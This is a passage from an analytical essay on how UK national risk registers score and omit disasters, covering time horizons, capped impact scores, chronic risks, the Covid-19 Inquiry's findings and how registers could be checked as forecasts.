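The UK matrix covers at most the next five years, and its top impact score starts at just over 1,000 deaths. The short horizon makes rare disasters look remote and leaves out dangers that are still growing. Because the impact scale is capped, a large accident gets the same score as a catastrophe that kills hundreds of thousands.

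### How the horizon changes the odds

A disaster that is unlikely in any five-year period can still be likely within a lifetime. If the chance is the same every year, it builds up like this:

| Chance each year | Within 5 years | Within 25 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 22% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.25% | 1% |

On the UK's likelihood bands, a hazard with a 1% yearly chance would score 3 over five years, 4 over 25 years and 5 over a century. A hazard with a 0.1% yearly chance would score 2, 3 and 4 over the same periods.

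A longer horizon raises every likelihood. It leaves risks in the same order if their yearly chances stay constant, but it can change the order if some are growing. Suppose a steady hazard has a 0.3% chance every year, while a growing one starts at 0.1% and doubles every five years. Over five years, the steady hazard is three times as likely (1.5% against 0.5%). Over 25 years, the growing one is twice as likely (14% against 7%). A five-year register would rank the steady hazard first until the growing one had nearly caught up, which might be too late for any protection that takes a decade to build.

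Flooding is an example of a risk that grows slowly. In its guide to the 2026 register, the UK government quotes an Environment Agency estimate that 6.3 million properties in England are at risk now, and that climate change could raise the figure to 8 million by 2050. Most of that increase would fall beyond the register's horizon.

The horizon also affects how much protection seems worth. Suppose a flood barrier lasts a century and prevents the same expected loss every year. Only 5% of the benefit comes in the first five years. Governments usually discount future benefits, which raises that share, but only to about a seventh at a rate of 3% a year. The register doesn't calculate such benefits, but an official who judged the barrier by the risk over the next five years would overlook most of its benefit.

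### Two periods on one axis

The UK judges the likelihood of attacks over two years and of everything else over five, then plots both on the same axis. Readers therefore have to adjust for the period before they can compare an attack with an accident, although the Cabinet Office said in 2023 that its common scale of 1 to 5 allows like-for-like comparison.

The UK matrix scores attacks by their chance over two years and accidents by their chance over five. If the threat level is constant, an attack with a chance *q* over two years has a chance of 1 − (1 − *q*)^(5/2) over five. An attack with a 3% chance over two years therefore has a 7.3% chance over five. It scores 3, but an accident with the same yearly chance scores 4.

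If officials judged threats over five years instead of two, any constant threat with a two-year chance between about 2% and 5% would move from a likelihood score of 3 to 4, and any between about 11% and 25% would move from 4 to 5. The 2026 edition puts both a pandemic and cyber attacks on infrastructure in the 5–25% column. If the cyber threat stayed constant, its two-year chance of 5–25% would become a five-year chance of 12–51%.

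Assessing attacks over a shorter period than accidents and natural hazards makes attacks look too unlikely by comparison. The Cabinet Office found in 2019 that its intelligence method tended to overstate the likelihood of attacks, but there is no reason to expect the two distortions to cancel out.

Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, warned in evidence for the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) that calculating the two kinds of likelihood differently could skew planning and funding.

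Officials use two years for attacks because malicious threats can change much faster than natural ones, so the assumption of a constant threat may well be wrong. But they could convert the other risks to two years, which would put all risks on the same timescale without forecasting attacks any further ahead. The pandemic's 5–25% chance over five years would become about 2–11% over two. This conversion assumes a constant chance only for accidents and natural hazards, where that assumption is more reasonable.

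### What the top impact score hides

An explosion that killed 1,001 people would score 5 for deaths, the same as the pandemic in the 2022 assessment, which had a planning figure of 840,000 deaths. The two are in the same row of the matrix, although the pandemic would kill about 840 times as many people.

The cell that holds a pandemic in 2026, for catastrophic risks with a 5–25% chance, therefore covers a more than 4,000-fold range in expected deaths. The low end is about 50, from a 5% chance of 1,001 deaths, and the high end is 210,000, from a 25% chance of 840,000. A cell in the middle of the grid covers only about a 25-fold range.

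Each lower score for deaths covers roughly a fivefold range. If the scale continued in the same way instead of stopping, it would look like this:

| Extended score | Deaths | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,001–5,000 | The explosion |
| 6 | 5,001–25,000 | |
| 7 | 25,001–125,000 | |
| 8 | 125,001–625,000 | UK deaths from Covid-19 by November 2021 (166,730) |
| 9 | 625,001–3.1 million | The pandemic scenario |
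| 10 | 3.1–15.6 million | |
| 11 | Over 15.6 million | The death of the whole population |

The register's impact scale has four scores for death tolls of up to 1,000 and only one for anything higher. The lower scores help planners distinguish a bad train crash from a minor one, but two catastrophes can both get the top score even if one is hundreds of times worse than the other.

The cap can also hide progress. In the scenario, a vaccine programme that halved the pandemic's death toll would save 420,000 lives without changing the pandemic's score. Ministers who judged their spending by whether it moved risks on the matrix would have little reason to pay for the programme.

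### What never reaches the matrix

The lowest likelihood band covers everything under 0.2%. If the 2019 entry threshold of a 1 in 100,000 chance per year still applies, the band covers a 40-fold range. A disaster that would kill 840,000 people has about 40 expected deaths at the bottom of the band and nearly 1,700 at the top, but it gets the same likelihood and impact scores in both cases.

Rarer disasters don't appear at all, however large they are. A hypothetical event that would kill all 67 million people in the country, with a yearly chance just under the threshold, has an expected toll of about 3,350 deaths over five years. It would be left off the register, while an accident with a 25% chance of killing 1,001 people, and so an expected toll of 250, would be in the top cell beside the pandemic.

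Planners can also exclude risks for reasons other than likelihood. The rule against scenarios that resemble existing ones prevents duplicate entries, but it also makes it easy to drop a rare and extreme form of a hazard already on the list. In papers on the 2019 method, the UK government (2024) also gave lack of evidence as a reason to put a proposed risk under review instead of assessing it. There is nearly always little evidence about new dangers, so this rule tends to delay their assessment until something has gone wrong.

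Sam Hilton, a research affiliate at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, drew on twelve interviews with civil servants for *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, submitted to the House of Lords inquiry. Hilton also criticised the classified assessment for doing too little to explore risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate, and those that are improbable but would do great harm.

The register also omits extreme versions of the risks it includes. Its reasonable worst case excludes what the government calls "highly unlikely extremes". These must be much rarer than "highly unlikely" means on the register's own likelihood scale, a 5–25% chance, because most of the scored scenarios are already less likely than that.

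How much this matters depends on how quickly the chances fall as the harm rises. In this invented example, three pandemics of different severity are possible over five years:

| Pandemic | Chance | Deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder | 20% | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Reasonable worst case | 5% | 840,000 | 42,000 |
| Extreme | 0.5% | 15 million | 75,000 |

The extreme pandemic accounts for more than 60% of the expected deaths, although it is only a tenth as likely as the one officials would score. If its chance were 0.05%, it would account for only 14%, and leaving it out would matter much less. Officials can't know how much the omission matters unless they make at least a rough estimate for the extreme pandemic.

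### What the critics recommended

The House of Lords committee on risk planning examined the assessment when it still covered two years. Vallance told the committee that with a two-year outlook "you get the wrong answer". Piers Millett, a biosecurity specialist, warned that people focus too much on likelihood and forget that some very rare events are too damaging to ignore. The committee concluded that the two-year period made officials underrate both unlikely and chronic risks.

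It recommended a five-year horizon with a yearly review, and a second assessment looking 15 years ahead for risks that are chronic, unlikely, unpredictable in timing or among the most serious. Over 15 years, a hazard with a 0.1% yearly chance would have about a 1.5% chance of happening.

The committee separately considered how fast a risk's likelihood changes, which researchers at the Alan Turing Institute called the risk's velocity. Frequent updates help with fast-moving risks because officials can correct a score soon after the evidence changes. But a register that covers only two years would still leave out a danger ten years away, even if officials revised it every month.

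The Royal Academy of Engineering, the UK's national academy for engineers, had a different solution after reviewing the 2019 method. In the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, it argued that likelihood should not be the main reason for giving a risk priority, because nobody can estimate it confidently for every risk. The Academy proposed judging each risk by its impact and by how well prepared the country is for it, in these steps:

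1. Officials write a range of scenarios for each risk, varying factors such as place and duration.
2. They estimate the harm across those scenarios before any response, including harms that many risks share.
3. They assess the country's preparedness for both the shared harms and those specific to the risk.
4. They plot impact against preparedness. The risks that most need attention are in the corner for high impact and low preparedness.

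Under this method, a rare catastrophe would no longer rank low just because it is rare. Its position would also change as preparations improved, which rarely happens on the current matrix. The Academy tried the approach on a flooding scenario with the environment department, the Environment Agency and others.

The new matrix's weakness is that it doesn't show likelihood. If the country were equally unprepared for a disaster with a 10% chance of happening and one with a 0.001% chance, they would be in the same place on the matrix, though the first should usually get more money. The Academy accepted that likelihood was still useful for natural hazards and for emergencies where responders couldn't expand their capacity quickly. It suggested adding some indication of likelihood to the matrix, but didn't investigate how.

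In *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk*, the New Zealand researchers Boyd and Wilson looked at national risk assessments more generally. They used a demonstration set of risks to test the choice of time horizon, discount rate, scenario and decision rule. Each choice affected how the risks looked, and therefore any ranking based on them. Their summary of the work includes an example in which two risks are close together in the high-priority corner of a matrix, although one has 20 times the expected deaths of the other.

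They also complained that national assessments leave out almost all of the largest risks. These risks seemed far more important than their absence from registers would suggest, even when estimated with assumptions that made them look smaller, such as a substantial discount rate and no weight for people not yet born. One can therefore object to the omission without accepting any unusual view about future generations.

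Boyd and Wilson recommended that governments justify their assumptions openly and discuss them with experts and the public. This would show which priorities depend on the choice of time horizon, though it wouldn't produce one correct horizon. For example, a ministry could publish its rankings for five years and for 50, and explain why any risk ranked very differently in the two.

A single government also has a weak incentive to prevent a disaster that would hit every country, since it would pay the full cost and receive only part of the benefit. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential risks to humanity should concern international policymakers*, found that the United Nations had not made up for this. In a large body of UN documents, 67 of the 97 mentions of existential risks were about nuclear war. They urged member states to seek UN action on other dangers, including supervolcanoes, engineered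 organisms and AI.

### What the government accepted

The government replied to the Lords committee in March 2022. In the UK government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), it agreed with the principle of reforming the assessment and accepted many of the particular changes. Together with later editions of the register, the reply gives this picture:

| Recommendation | Made by | Result |
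|---|---|---|
| Look five years ahead | House of Lords | Adopted for non-malicious risks, with two years kept for attacks |
| Add 15-year assessments | House of Lords | No commitment |
| Use several scenarios for a risk | House of Lords, Royal Academy of Engineering | Accepted where they would reduce uncertainty and where impacts and responses would differ |
| Assess chronic risks separately | Royal Academy of Engineering | Adopted |
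| Plot impact against vulnerability as well as likelihood | House of Lords | The government agreed to consider a greater focus on vulnerability |
| Plot impact against preparedness | Royal Academy of Engineering | Not adopted in the public matrix, which still used likelihood in 2026 |

The government described periods of "up to 5 years" without expressly refusing the 15-year assessments, then went on to its next reform. Its closest offer was a project by the Government Office for Science on how long-term trends, such as an ageing population, could interact with the listed risks or create new ones. The project would help officials imagine future dangers, but it wouldn't give an unlikely disaster a second likelihood score.

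Extending the horizon from two years to five was an improvement, but it didn't change where a hazard with a 1% yearly chance sits on the matrix. The chance of that hazard occurring rises from 2% over two years to 4.9% over five, and both score 3. The cap also gives 1,001 deaths the same impact score as 840,000, however long the horizon.

### The separate list of chronic risks

The government moved many chronic, longer-term risks off the matrix, which had been hard to score for years. Under the 2019 method, the owners of these risks had to write the worst case as an increase or decrease in the problem over a set period. An owner might have described a rise in modern slavery over two years, which is a much less natural scenario than a single explosion. The Royal Academy of Engineering found that assessors struggled to define a worst case for such risks and to measure its impact.

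The *Chronic risks analysis* of July 2025 has no scores for likelihood or impact. The UK government says that chronic risks last too long and are too closely tied to wider systems for the usual probabilities to work well. The analysis lists 26 chronic risks under seven themes: security, technology, geopolitics, the environment, society, biosecurity and the economy. Only 25 have published chapters, because the government is still reviewing its analysis of end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message.

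The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science prepared each chapter in three stages:

1. They gathered evidence on the present state of the problem, and academics and other departments challenged it.
2. They used existing government scenarios, or held workshops where there were none, to explore how the problem might develop.
3. They mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another.

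The analysis comes with a workshop exercise for organisations. Participants choose several chronic risks and write short scenarios in which those risks combine. They then trace the consequences of the most challenging scenario in stages, from one year ahead to 20 years and beyond, and decide what they should change now. In the government's example, AI-designed ransomware becomes a bigger threat while companies can't find enough security staff.

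This method is better than a matrix for finding connections, and it extends much further into the future. But it can't help a minister decide whether antimicrobial resistance deserves more money than flooding, because it doesn't put the two on a common scale.

Some chronic risks could be compared with acute ones by expected deaths. The Cabinet Office estimated in 2023 that antimicrobial resistance, in which drugs stop working against infections, causes 7,600 deaths in the UK each year. At that rate it would kill 38,000 people in five years. That is just under the low end of the range for the country's most prominent acute risk, a pandemic, whose scenario has an expected toll of 42,000 to 210,000 deaths over the same period.

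If officials scored five years of those deaths on the ordinary matrix, antimicrobial resistance would be in the top right-hand corner, with a likelihood above 25% and a catastrophic impact. No acute risk was in that corner in 2026. Serious and organised crime, which costs at least £37 billion a year, would also be there.

Governments still have a good reason to separate drug-resistant infections from pandemics. Resistant infections kill people throughout the year, while a pandemic can fill hospitals in a few weeks. Resistant infections require better prescribing and new drugs, and a pandemic also requires emergency beds. But both compete for public money, and a government can compare them by estimated deaths while planning for each separately.

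The UK government has kept some links between its acute and chronic risk lists. Whenever officials update the register, risk owners must show how chronic risks appear in, interact with and worsen acute emergencies. In its 2025 resilience plan, the government gave the example of competition for critical minerals, which could lead to a conflict and so to an attack on a British partner. It also promised guidance to help local planners use the chronic list.

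These links capture a chronic risk only through emergencies already in the register. Officials update the classified assessment of acute risks several times a year, but the analysis of chronic risks is a snapshot that they plan to replace before the end of this Parliament. That is slow for subjects such as cyber security and AI, another of the 26 chronic risks.

Separating acute from chronic risks doesn't help with very rare disasters either. A supervolcanic eruption would be a sudden emergency, so it isn't a chronic risk, but if its yearly chance is below the register's threshold, it doesn't qualify as an acute one. It could be missing from both lists even if officials apply the rules for each correctly.

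### A US assessment built for extremes

The United States has tried selecting risks by the size of the catastrophe. In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. A global catastrophic risk threatens worldwide harm, and an existential risk threatens human extinction. The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA asked a research centre that RAND runs for them to help.

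RAND (2024) assessed six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, severe pandemics, and supervolcanoes. Several of these would probably fall below the minimum likelihood for a register with a five-year horizon. Over 30 years, a hazard with a 0.1% yearly chance has a 3% chance of happening, and one with a 1% yearly chance has a 26% chance.

RAND found that AI could make other catastrophes, including nuclear war and pandemics, worse or more likely. It also found that AI could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, and might leave people without meaningful control over their future. AI is therefore harder to list as a separate hazard than an asteroid strike. If AI makes an engineered pandemic more likely, the added risk belongs under both AI and pandemics, and an analyst who adds the two together will count it twice.

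The 30-year horizon suits volcanic eruptions better than AI. Geologists can study many thousands of years of eruptions, and the rate is unlikely to change much by the 2050s. AI has no comparable record, and its abilities have changed greatly in the two years since RAND's report. A long horizon lets assessors include dangers like AI, but it doesn't make their estimates reliable.

The American approach also lacks the UK register's common scale for comparing hazards. Officials can't tell from a list of six global hazards whether a dollar is better spent on supervolcanoes or on ordinary floods. To compare them, they would need a scale that covers both, with enough room at the top for worldwide harm and at the bottom for very small probabilities.

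### The case for short horizons and a cap

British officials have practical reasons for using short time horizons. Roger Hargreaves, then head of the Cabinet Office's emergency planning team, told the House of Lords committee that a shorter period allowed a more nuanced account of a risk, because the risk's direction became less certain over time. The UK government said in 2022 that the uncertainty about attacks became unacceptably high beyond two years.

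Planners also need scenarios for which they can staff and pay for a response. A hospital manager can work out how many beds and nurses a defined outbreak would require, and a council can rent space for a certain number of evacuees. Neither can do much to plan for a scenario in which most of the population dies. The Royal Academy of Engineering criticised short horizons for leaving too little time to build long-term protection, but it also warned that very long ones could make it unclear who is responsible for acting.

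Small probabilities are also hard to estimate from experience. Suppose a country has 300 years of good records and a certain disaster never appears in them. If the yearly chance were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no such disaster. A yearly chance above 1% is therefore doubtful, but the records are too short to tell 0.5% from 0.005%. Ruling out a chance above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 years of records.

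The cap does less harm to planners than to people who read only the matrix. Officials combine the largest plausible consequences from all the scenarios into national planning assumptions, which describe the scale and duration of those consequences. Someone planning mortuary space can therefore use an estimated number of deaths instead of a score of 5. The top score also triggers planning that a disaster needs whether it would kill 2,000 people or 800,000. According to the UK government (2025), each catastrophic risk has a central operational plan that sets out the roles of the Cabinet Office and the lead department.

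These are strong arguments for using short-term, limited scenarios to plan, but much weaker ones for using them to rank risks. A shorter horizon changes the number officials calculate from the yearly chance of a solar storm, but doesn't make that yearly chance any easier to estimate. Leaving out a danger because its probability is uncertain affects the ranking in the same way as setting the probability to zero, which is usually a worse guess than a wide range.

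The national assessment didn't have to cover the near future as well, because the government had other ways to monitor it. In 2022, for example, a committee of officials was meeting every quarter to review emergencies that might happen in the next six months.

Officials could keep the present scenarios for planners and publish yearly likelihoods and extra impact scores above 5 alongside them. They could then give the few risks with the largest possible tolls a longer assessment, as the House of Lords committee proposed. Most hospital managers and council planners would never need this assessment, but it would be necessary for people deciding whether to spend money now preparing for a disaster that will probably not happen while they are in office.

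## How well have registers anticipated what happened?

British officials have usually listed something like the emergency that happened, though they have sometimes got its size or form badly wrong and have missed a few emergencies altogether. In 2019, for example, the UK's classified assessment had entries for a devastating influenza pandemic and a small outbreak of a new coronavirus, but not for a coronavirus pandemic. No government seems to publish a check of its probabilities, so it is unknown whether the British ones are accurate.

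### What officials expected before Covid-19

Before the pandemic, officials assessed influenza separately from emerging infectious diseases such as Zika, which are newly recognised or have recently become more common. The first two rows below come from the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017), except for the influenza likelihood. That comes from the classified assessment behind the register, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released. The last two rows come from the 2019 classified assessment.

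| Entry | Likelihood | People ill | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza, 2017 | About 1 in 20 over five years (score 4) | Up to half the population | 20,000–750,000 |
| Emerging infectious disease, 2017 | Lower than for influenza | Several thousand | Up to 100 |
| Pandemic influenza, 2019 | 1–2% a year (score 3) | 32.8 million | 820,000 |
| Emerging infectious disease, 2019 | Between 1 in 200 and 1 in 20 over two years (score 3) | 2,000 | 200 |

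In 2019 the two diseases had the same likelihood score, but the influenza scenario had 4,100 times as many deaths.

The influenza score had fallen from 4 to 3. In *Influenza-type Disease Pandemic* (2024), the full version of the 2019 entry, the Department of Health and Social Care attributed the fall entirely to assessing likelihood over two years instead of five. It had counted four influenza pandemics in 100 years, one with a fatality rate like the scenario's, and rated its confidence in the likelihood as high. That confidence is hard to justify, because one event in a century fits yearly chances from well under 0.1% to about 5%.

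Officials were much less sure about emerging diseases. The Department of Health's *Risk assessment template* (2018), an earlier version of the 2019 entry, modelled the outbreak on Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease that infected 186 people and killed 38 in South Korea after a single traveller brought it there in 2015. Officials assumed that a similar disease in the UK would mostly infect hospital patients, health workers and close contacts of the sick. They expected 40 to 70 deaths, no school closures and a cost of £6.9 billion, much of it from lost tourism. In the final version, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) released, they raised the expected deaths to 200.

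Covid-19 had killed 166,730 people in the UK by November 2021. That is more than 800 times the death toll in the 2019 entry for emerging diseases, and about a fifth of the toll in the influenza entry. The comparison with influenza understates how deadly Covid-19 was, because the influenza scenario included no lockdowns or other measures to slow the disease.

### How the split steered planning towards influenza

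The preparations officials listed for influenza were surveillance, stockpiles of medicine, extra hospital capacity and plans for handling large numbers of bodies. For an emerging disease, they listed contact tracing, isolation units and places to quarantine people, but only for about 2,000 cases. In 2020 the country needed contact tracing and quarantine for millions, and officials hadn't listed either under the pandemic entry.

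The Cabinet Office also used the influenza entry in 2019 to set the national planning assumption for excess deaths, which was the number most planners saw. That assumption takes the largest figure from any scenario, so an outbreak with 200 deaths had no effect on it.

Chapter 2 of the UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2015) describes a plan to keep enough antivirals to treat half the population, but these were influenza drugs and of little use against a coronavirus. The government also intended to base its response to any new infection on its plans for influenza and for severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), the coronavirus disease that spread from Asia in 2002–03.

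The SARS plan may not have existed. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for a UK-wide plan for SARS, MERS or any similar disease and never received one. It found only interim plans that two health agencies had written for themselves, in 2003 and 2014.

Some of the influenza planning suited Covid-19, such as the arrangements for a surge in hospital patients. Planners who had actually prepared for 820,000 deaths would have been ready for the number that Covid-19 caused. But a health department can't tell from a death toll alone whether to buy antivirals or build testing laboratories.

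### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found

The Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, reported on preparedness in July 2024. It blamed the health department and the Cabinet Office's emergency planning team for a "fundamental error" in leaving out a new pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

Several witnesses called Covid-19 a black swan, an event too far outside experience for anyone to have foreseen. The Inquiry disagreed, because coronaviruses had already caused the SARS and MERS outbreaks. It accepted that influenza was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk, and that experts across the Western world had said so. It also considered it rational to include both an influenza pandemic and a smaller outbreak, as long as officials considered other possibilities too.

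This criticism rests mostly on what officials knew at the time. In 2013 scientific advisers warned health officials that a new airborne disease would probably emerge, but that nobody could yet estimate its likelihood or impact more precisely. In 2018 the officials wrote that such a disease could spread continuously between people. They still estimated a small death toll, and the caveats had little influence on planning.

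Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office team from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that it didn't have the capacity to develop multiple pandemic scenarios. But health officials had already worked out three variations for the 2019 influenza entry:

- a virus that killed 10% of those who fell ill, for 3.28 million deaths
- a moderate pandemic like those of 1957 and 1968, with 65,600 deaths
- the main scenario with effective antivirals, which cut the toll to 328,000.

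They had varied the severity and the treatment but not the disease. One variation with a coronavirus would probably have been more useful than any of these.

The Inquiry's second criticism was that officials planned to cope with a pandemic's effects but gave little thought to stopping its spread. They left countermeasures out of the main influenza scenario because they couldn't predict how well any would work against an unknown virus. That was a reasonable way to measure the danger, but planners came to treat the deaths in the scenario as inevitable. In 2013 Sir Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister that departments used the assessment fairly well to handle emergencies but inconsistently to prevent them. He repeated the point twice in 2014.

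Officials had also assessed emergencies mostly one at a time, ignoring the damage that a response could do. The lockdown contributed to a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020, but nobody had assessed the risks of imposing one before the pandemic. Sir Patrick Vallance, Walport's successor, had warned the Cabinet Office in July 2019 that its method didn't capture connections between risks well enough. Hammond agreed that officials should explore this, but the pandemic began before they did.

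Officials had judged vulnerability mainly by age and existing illness. The Inquiry found that they had paid too little attention to poverty and poor general health, which made some groups much more likely to fall ill and die. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had largely copied the UK method, so they repeated its mistakes. The main change the Scottish Government made in its own assessment was to replace the UK population figures with Scottish ones.

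Finally, the Inquiry found that the assessment was too loosely connected to the country's capacity to respond. If the UK could test people and trace their contacts on a large scale, a new disease would do less harm and should get a lower impact score, but officials had no systematic way to make that adjustment.

### What the government changed

The Inquiry recommended that all four governments stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and consider a wider range. It also recommended that they assess prevention, combined emergencies, long-term risks, vulnerable people and the country's capabilities.

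The UK Government (2025) broadly agreed, but kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for building general capabilities. It had added an analysis of linked risks in 2023 and issued new guidance on vulnerable groups in October 2024. It said departments must now develop several scenarios for each risk, and promised to show the variations more prominently and state the assumptions behind each scenario more clearly. It also promised to pilot by 2026 the Royal Academy of Engineering's method of judging risks by preparedness instead of likelihood.

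For pandemics, the government now plans by how a disease spreads. The health department is preparing a response plan for respiratory diseases first, followed by plans for the other four routes:

- oral, through food or water
- blood and sexual contact
- touch
- vectors, such as mosquitoes.

Under this approach, the respiratory plan covers both influenza and Covid-19, so officials don't have to guess which virus will come next. But two diseases that spread by the same route can need different responses. Influenza usually causes symptoms within one to three days of infection, which leaves contact tracers little time, while a disease with a longer incubation period gives them more. A respiratory plan will therefore need options for both short and long incubation periods.

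The register's main pandemic scenario is still a single respiratory one, so the wider range of scenarios is mostly in the plans behind it. Local planners who see only the main scenario could focus on it as narrowly as their predecessors did on influenza.

### Volcanic ash, a software fault and swine flu

The register had no entry for volcanic ash in April 2010, when the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted and closed the airspace over much of the UK and northern Europe for six days. The eruption was relatively small. It caused so much disruption because high pressure and north-westerly winds brought the ash to some of the world's busiest air routes.

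By 2015 officials had added volcanic hazards to the register. They included both ash eruptions like the one that surprised them in 2010 and eruptions that release mostly gas, like that of Laki in 1783–84, which was followed by crop failures and thousands of excess deaths. Laki had been on record for more than 200 years, so officials could have listed Icelandic volcanoes before 2010. They probably didn't consider them because earlier eruptions hadn't disrupted air travel.

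Officials could use general emergency plans to help stranded travellers, but not to determine how much ash an aircraft could safely fly through. Leaving a hazard off the register matters most when the emergency raises a technical question like this that nobody has prepared for.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 exposed a different gap. The register had several entries for cyber attacks, but the outage wasn't an attack, and the register had no entry for digital resilience failure until the government added one in 2026. This omission probably did less harm than the one in 2010, because hospitals and airports that had planned for a cyber attack could use many of the same backup procedures.

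Swine flu is the clearest example of a hazard that occurred soon after it was listed. UK officials ranked an influenza pandemic as the highest-impact risk in their first register, in August 2008, and one began the following year. But it was much milder than the register's scenario. The government kept pandemics at the top of its 2010 register, arguing that one mild outbreak didn't make a severe one less likely. That reasoning was sound, but officials could also have used it to defend a wrong estimate.

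Floods have also fallen well short of the worst case. Storms in the winter of 2015–16 cost about £1.6 billion and flooded 17,600 properties. An example scenario that officials used in 2016 had floods affecting up to 360,000 properties.

### How many of the 2025–26 emergencies were on the list?

In its July 2026 review of the previous year, the UK government listed eight emergencies that had needed a response from several departments. Most closely resemble a registered risk:

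| Emergency | Closest registered risk | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Heat and drought, summer 2025 | Heatwave, drought | Clear |
| Attack on a Manchester synagogue, October 2025 | Terrorism in public places | Clear |
| Storms Chandra, Goretti and Ingrid, January 2026 | Storms | Clear |
| Conflict in the Middle East | Disruption to global oil trade routes | Partial |
| Meningitis B outbreak in Kent | Outbreak of an emerging infectious disease | Weak |
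| Attack in Golders Green | Terrorism in public places | Clear |
| Hantavirus outbreak on the ship MV *Hondius*, May 2026 | Outbreak of an emerging infectious disease | Partial |
| Record heat, June 2026 | Heatwave | Clear |

Five of the eight match clearly and two match partially. Meningitis B fits worst because it is a long-established disease. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF CRR Matrix* (2026), a local forum's list of risks, has only two titles for outbreaks of human disease, one for pandemics and one for emerging infections. Neither describes a local outbreak of a familiar disease that needs a rapid vaccination campaign.

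This is a good result, but the test was easy because an official with about 90 broad titles to choose from could find a near match for almost any emergency. The government's list of eight is also selective. It includes none of the several major cyber attacks that ministers mentioned in the same document.

The matches are based on the type of emergency and provide little information about its severity. For example, both terrorist attacks killed far fewer people than the register's impact score for terrorism in public places implies. Planners need to know how much harm to prepare for, as well as that terrorists will probably attack, and they can't work out the amount of harm from these events.

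The Middle East conflict is the most interesting test of the probabilities. In the January 2025 register, officials gave disruption to global oil trade routes a 1–5% chance. By July 2026, the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers carry much of the world's oil, had closed. If the closure was as severe as the scenario, an event with at most a 5% chance had happened within 18 months. This doesn't prove the score wrong, because in a list this long an unlikely risk will occasionally occur. Only the record of many scores could show whether such risks occur more often than their scores imply.

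### How to score a register as a forecast

A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on each of 100 days is well calibrated if it rains on about 10 of them. Officials could test a register in the same way:

1. They save every likelihood score on the day they publish it, with its scenario and time period.
2. They write down in advance what would count as the scenario happening, such as a number of deaths or of homes without power.
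3. At the end of the period, people who didn't set the scores decide which scenarios happened.
4. They group the risks by likelihood band and compare the number that happened with the number expected.

Suppose a register has 20 risks in each of the four lower bands, all judged over five years:

| Likelihood band | Expected number that happen |
|---|---|
| Under 0.2% | Fewer than 0.04 |
| 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2 |
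| 1–5% | 0.2–1 |
| 5–25% | 1–5 |

If ten of the 20 risks in the 5–25% band happened, officials would almost certainly have set some of the likelihoods too low. Even if every risk had a 25% chance, the probability of ten or more happening would be only about 1%, assuming the risks are independent. If none happened, the result would be harder to interpret, because the probability of that would be 36% if every risk had a 5% chance but only 0.3% if each had a 25% chance.

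### Why such a check is difficult

Rare events provide very little evidence about whether a register's likelihoods are right. Suppose officials give each of 20 risks a 3% chance of happening within five years, when the true figure is 0.3%. There is a 94% chance that none of them happens in that time, but there would be a 54% chance of the same result even if the officials were right. The 3% would look clearly too high only after about 25 years without a single event. For the 20 risks in the lowest band, officials would have to wait more than a century to expect even one event.

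Linked risks make the count less informative. If ten risks each have a 10% chance of happening and all depend on the same cause, none of them happens in nine periods out of ten, and all of them happen in the tenth. Even though the 10% figures are correct, the register seems to overstate the risks in most periods and greatly understate them in one. Under the 2019 method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry also released, officials scored single events but not combinations of risks, so a checker couldn't easily correct for this.

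Officials also keep changing what they score. Between 2016 and 2022 they changed the period for the pandemic entry from five years to two and back to five, and replaced influenza with an unspecified disease. Since 2025 they have updated scores whenever the evidence changes, so many forecasts will be replaced before their period ends. Researchers could still check the original forecasts, but only if officials had kept them.

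It can be unclear whether a scenario has happened. Covid-19 was caused by a new airborne coronavirus from abroad, as in the 2019 entry for emerging diseases. But officials using the 2018 template had to estimate the chance of the scenario or one "of a similar magnitude", and Covid-19 hardly qualifies because it killed more than 800 times as many people as in the scenario. The influenza entry was closer in scale but described a different virus. Covid-19 could therefore count as a success for both entries or for neither, depending on how strictly a match is defined. On the strict reading, officials hadn't estimated the probability of a coronavirus pandemic.

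Successful prevention also makes registers harder to check, because a disaster that never happens may have been prevented or may never have been likely. Foot and mouth disease cost the UK around £8 billion in 2001 but only £15 million when it returned in 2007, a difference the Cabinet Office attributed to much better response arrangements. Someone who looked only at the 2007 outbreak might conclude that officials had exaggerated the danger, when they had reduced it. Publishing likelihoods with and without the planned response would help, although nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

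Officials could reduce some of these problems by testing the estimates that go into a score. They could compare the predicted and actual numbers of severe storms and imported infections, or the predicted and actual time needed to restore power after a cut, because these events happen often enough to provide evidence. Several countries could also pool their results, but they would first have to agree on common scenarios.

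The UK government publishes an annual list of emergencies but doesn't compare them with the likelihoods it had given them. This list is the closest it has publicly come to checking its estimates. It could start making that comparison with the risks it scores above 5%, for which five years of results might be enough to reveal a serious error.

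## Do registers change what governments prepare for and pay for?

A risk on the UK register has an official owner and some influence on national planning, but it doesn't automatically receive funding, according to *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending for Parliament. The report is the most detailed public account of what happened to a single risk after officials listed it. Space weather forecasting improved a great deal, but most of the response plans were missing or untested.

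### From a score to a plan

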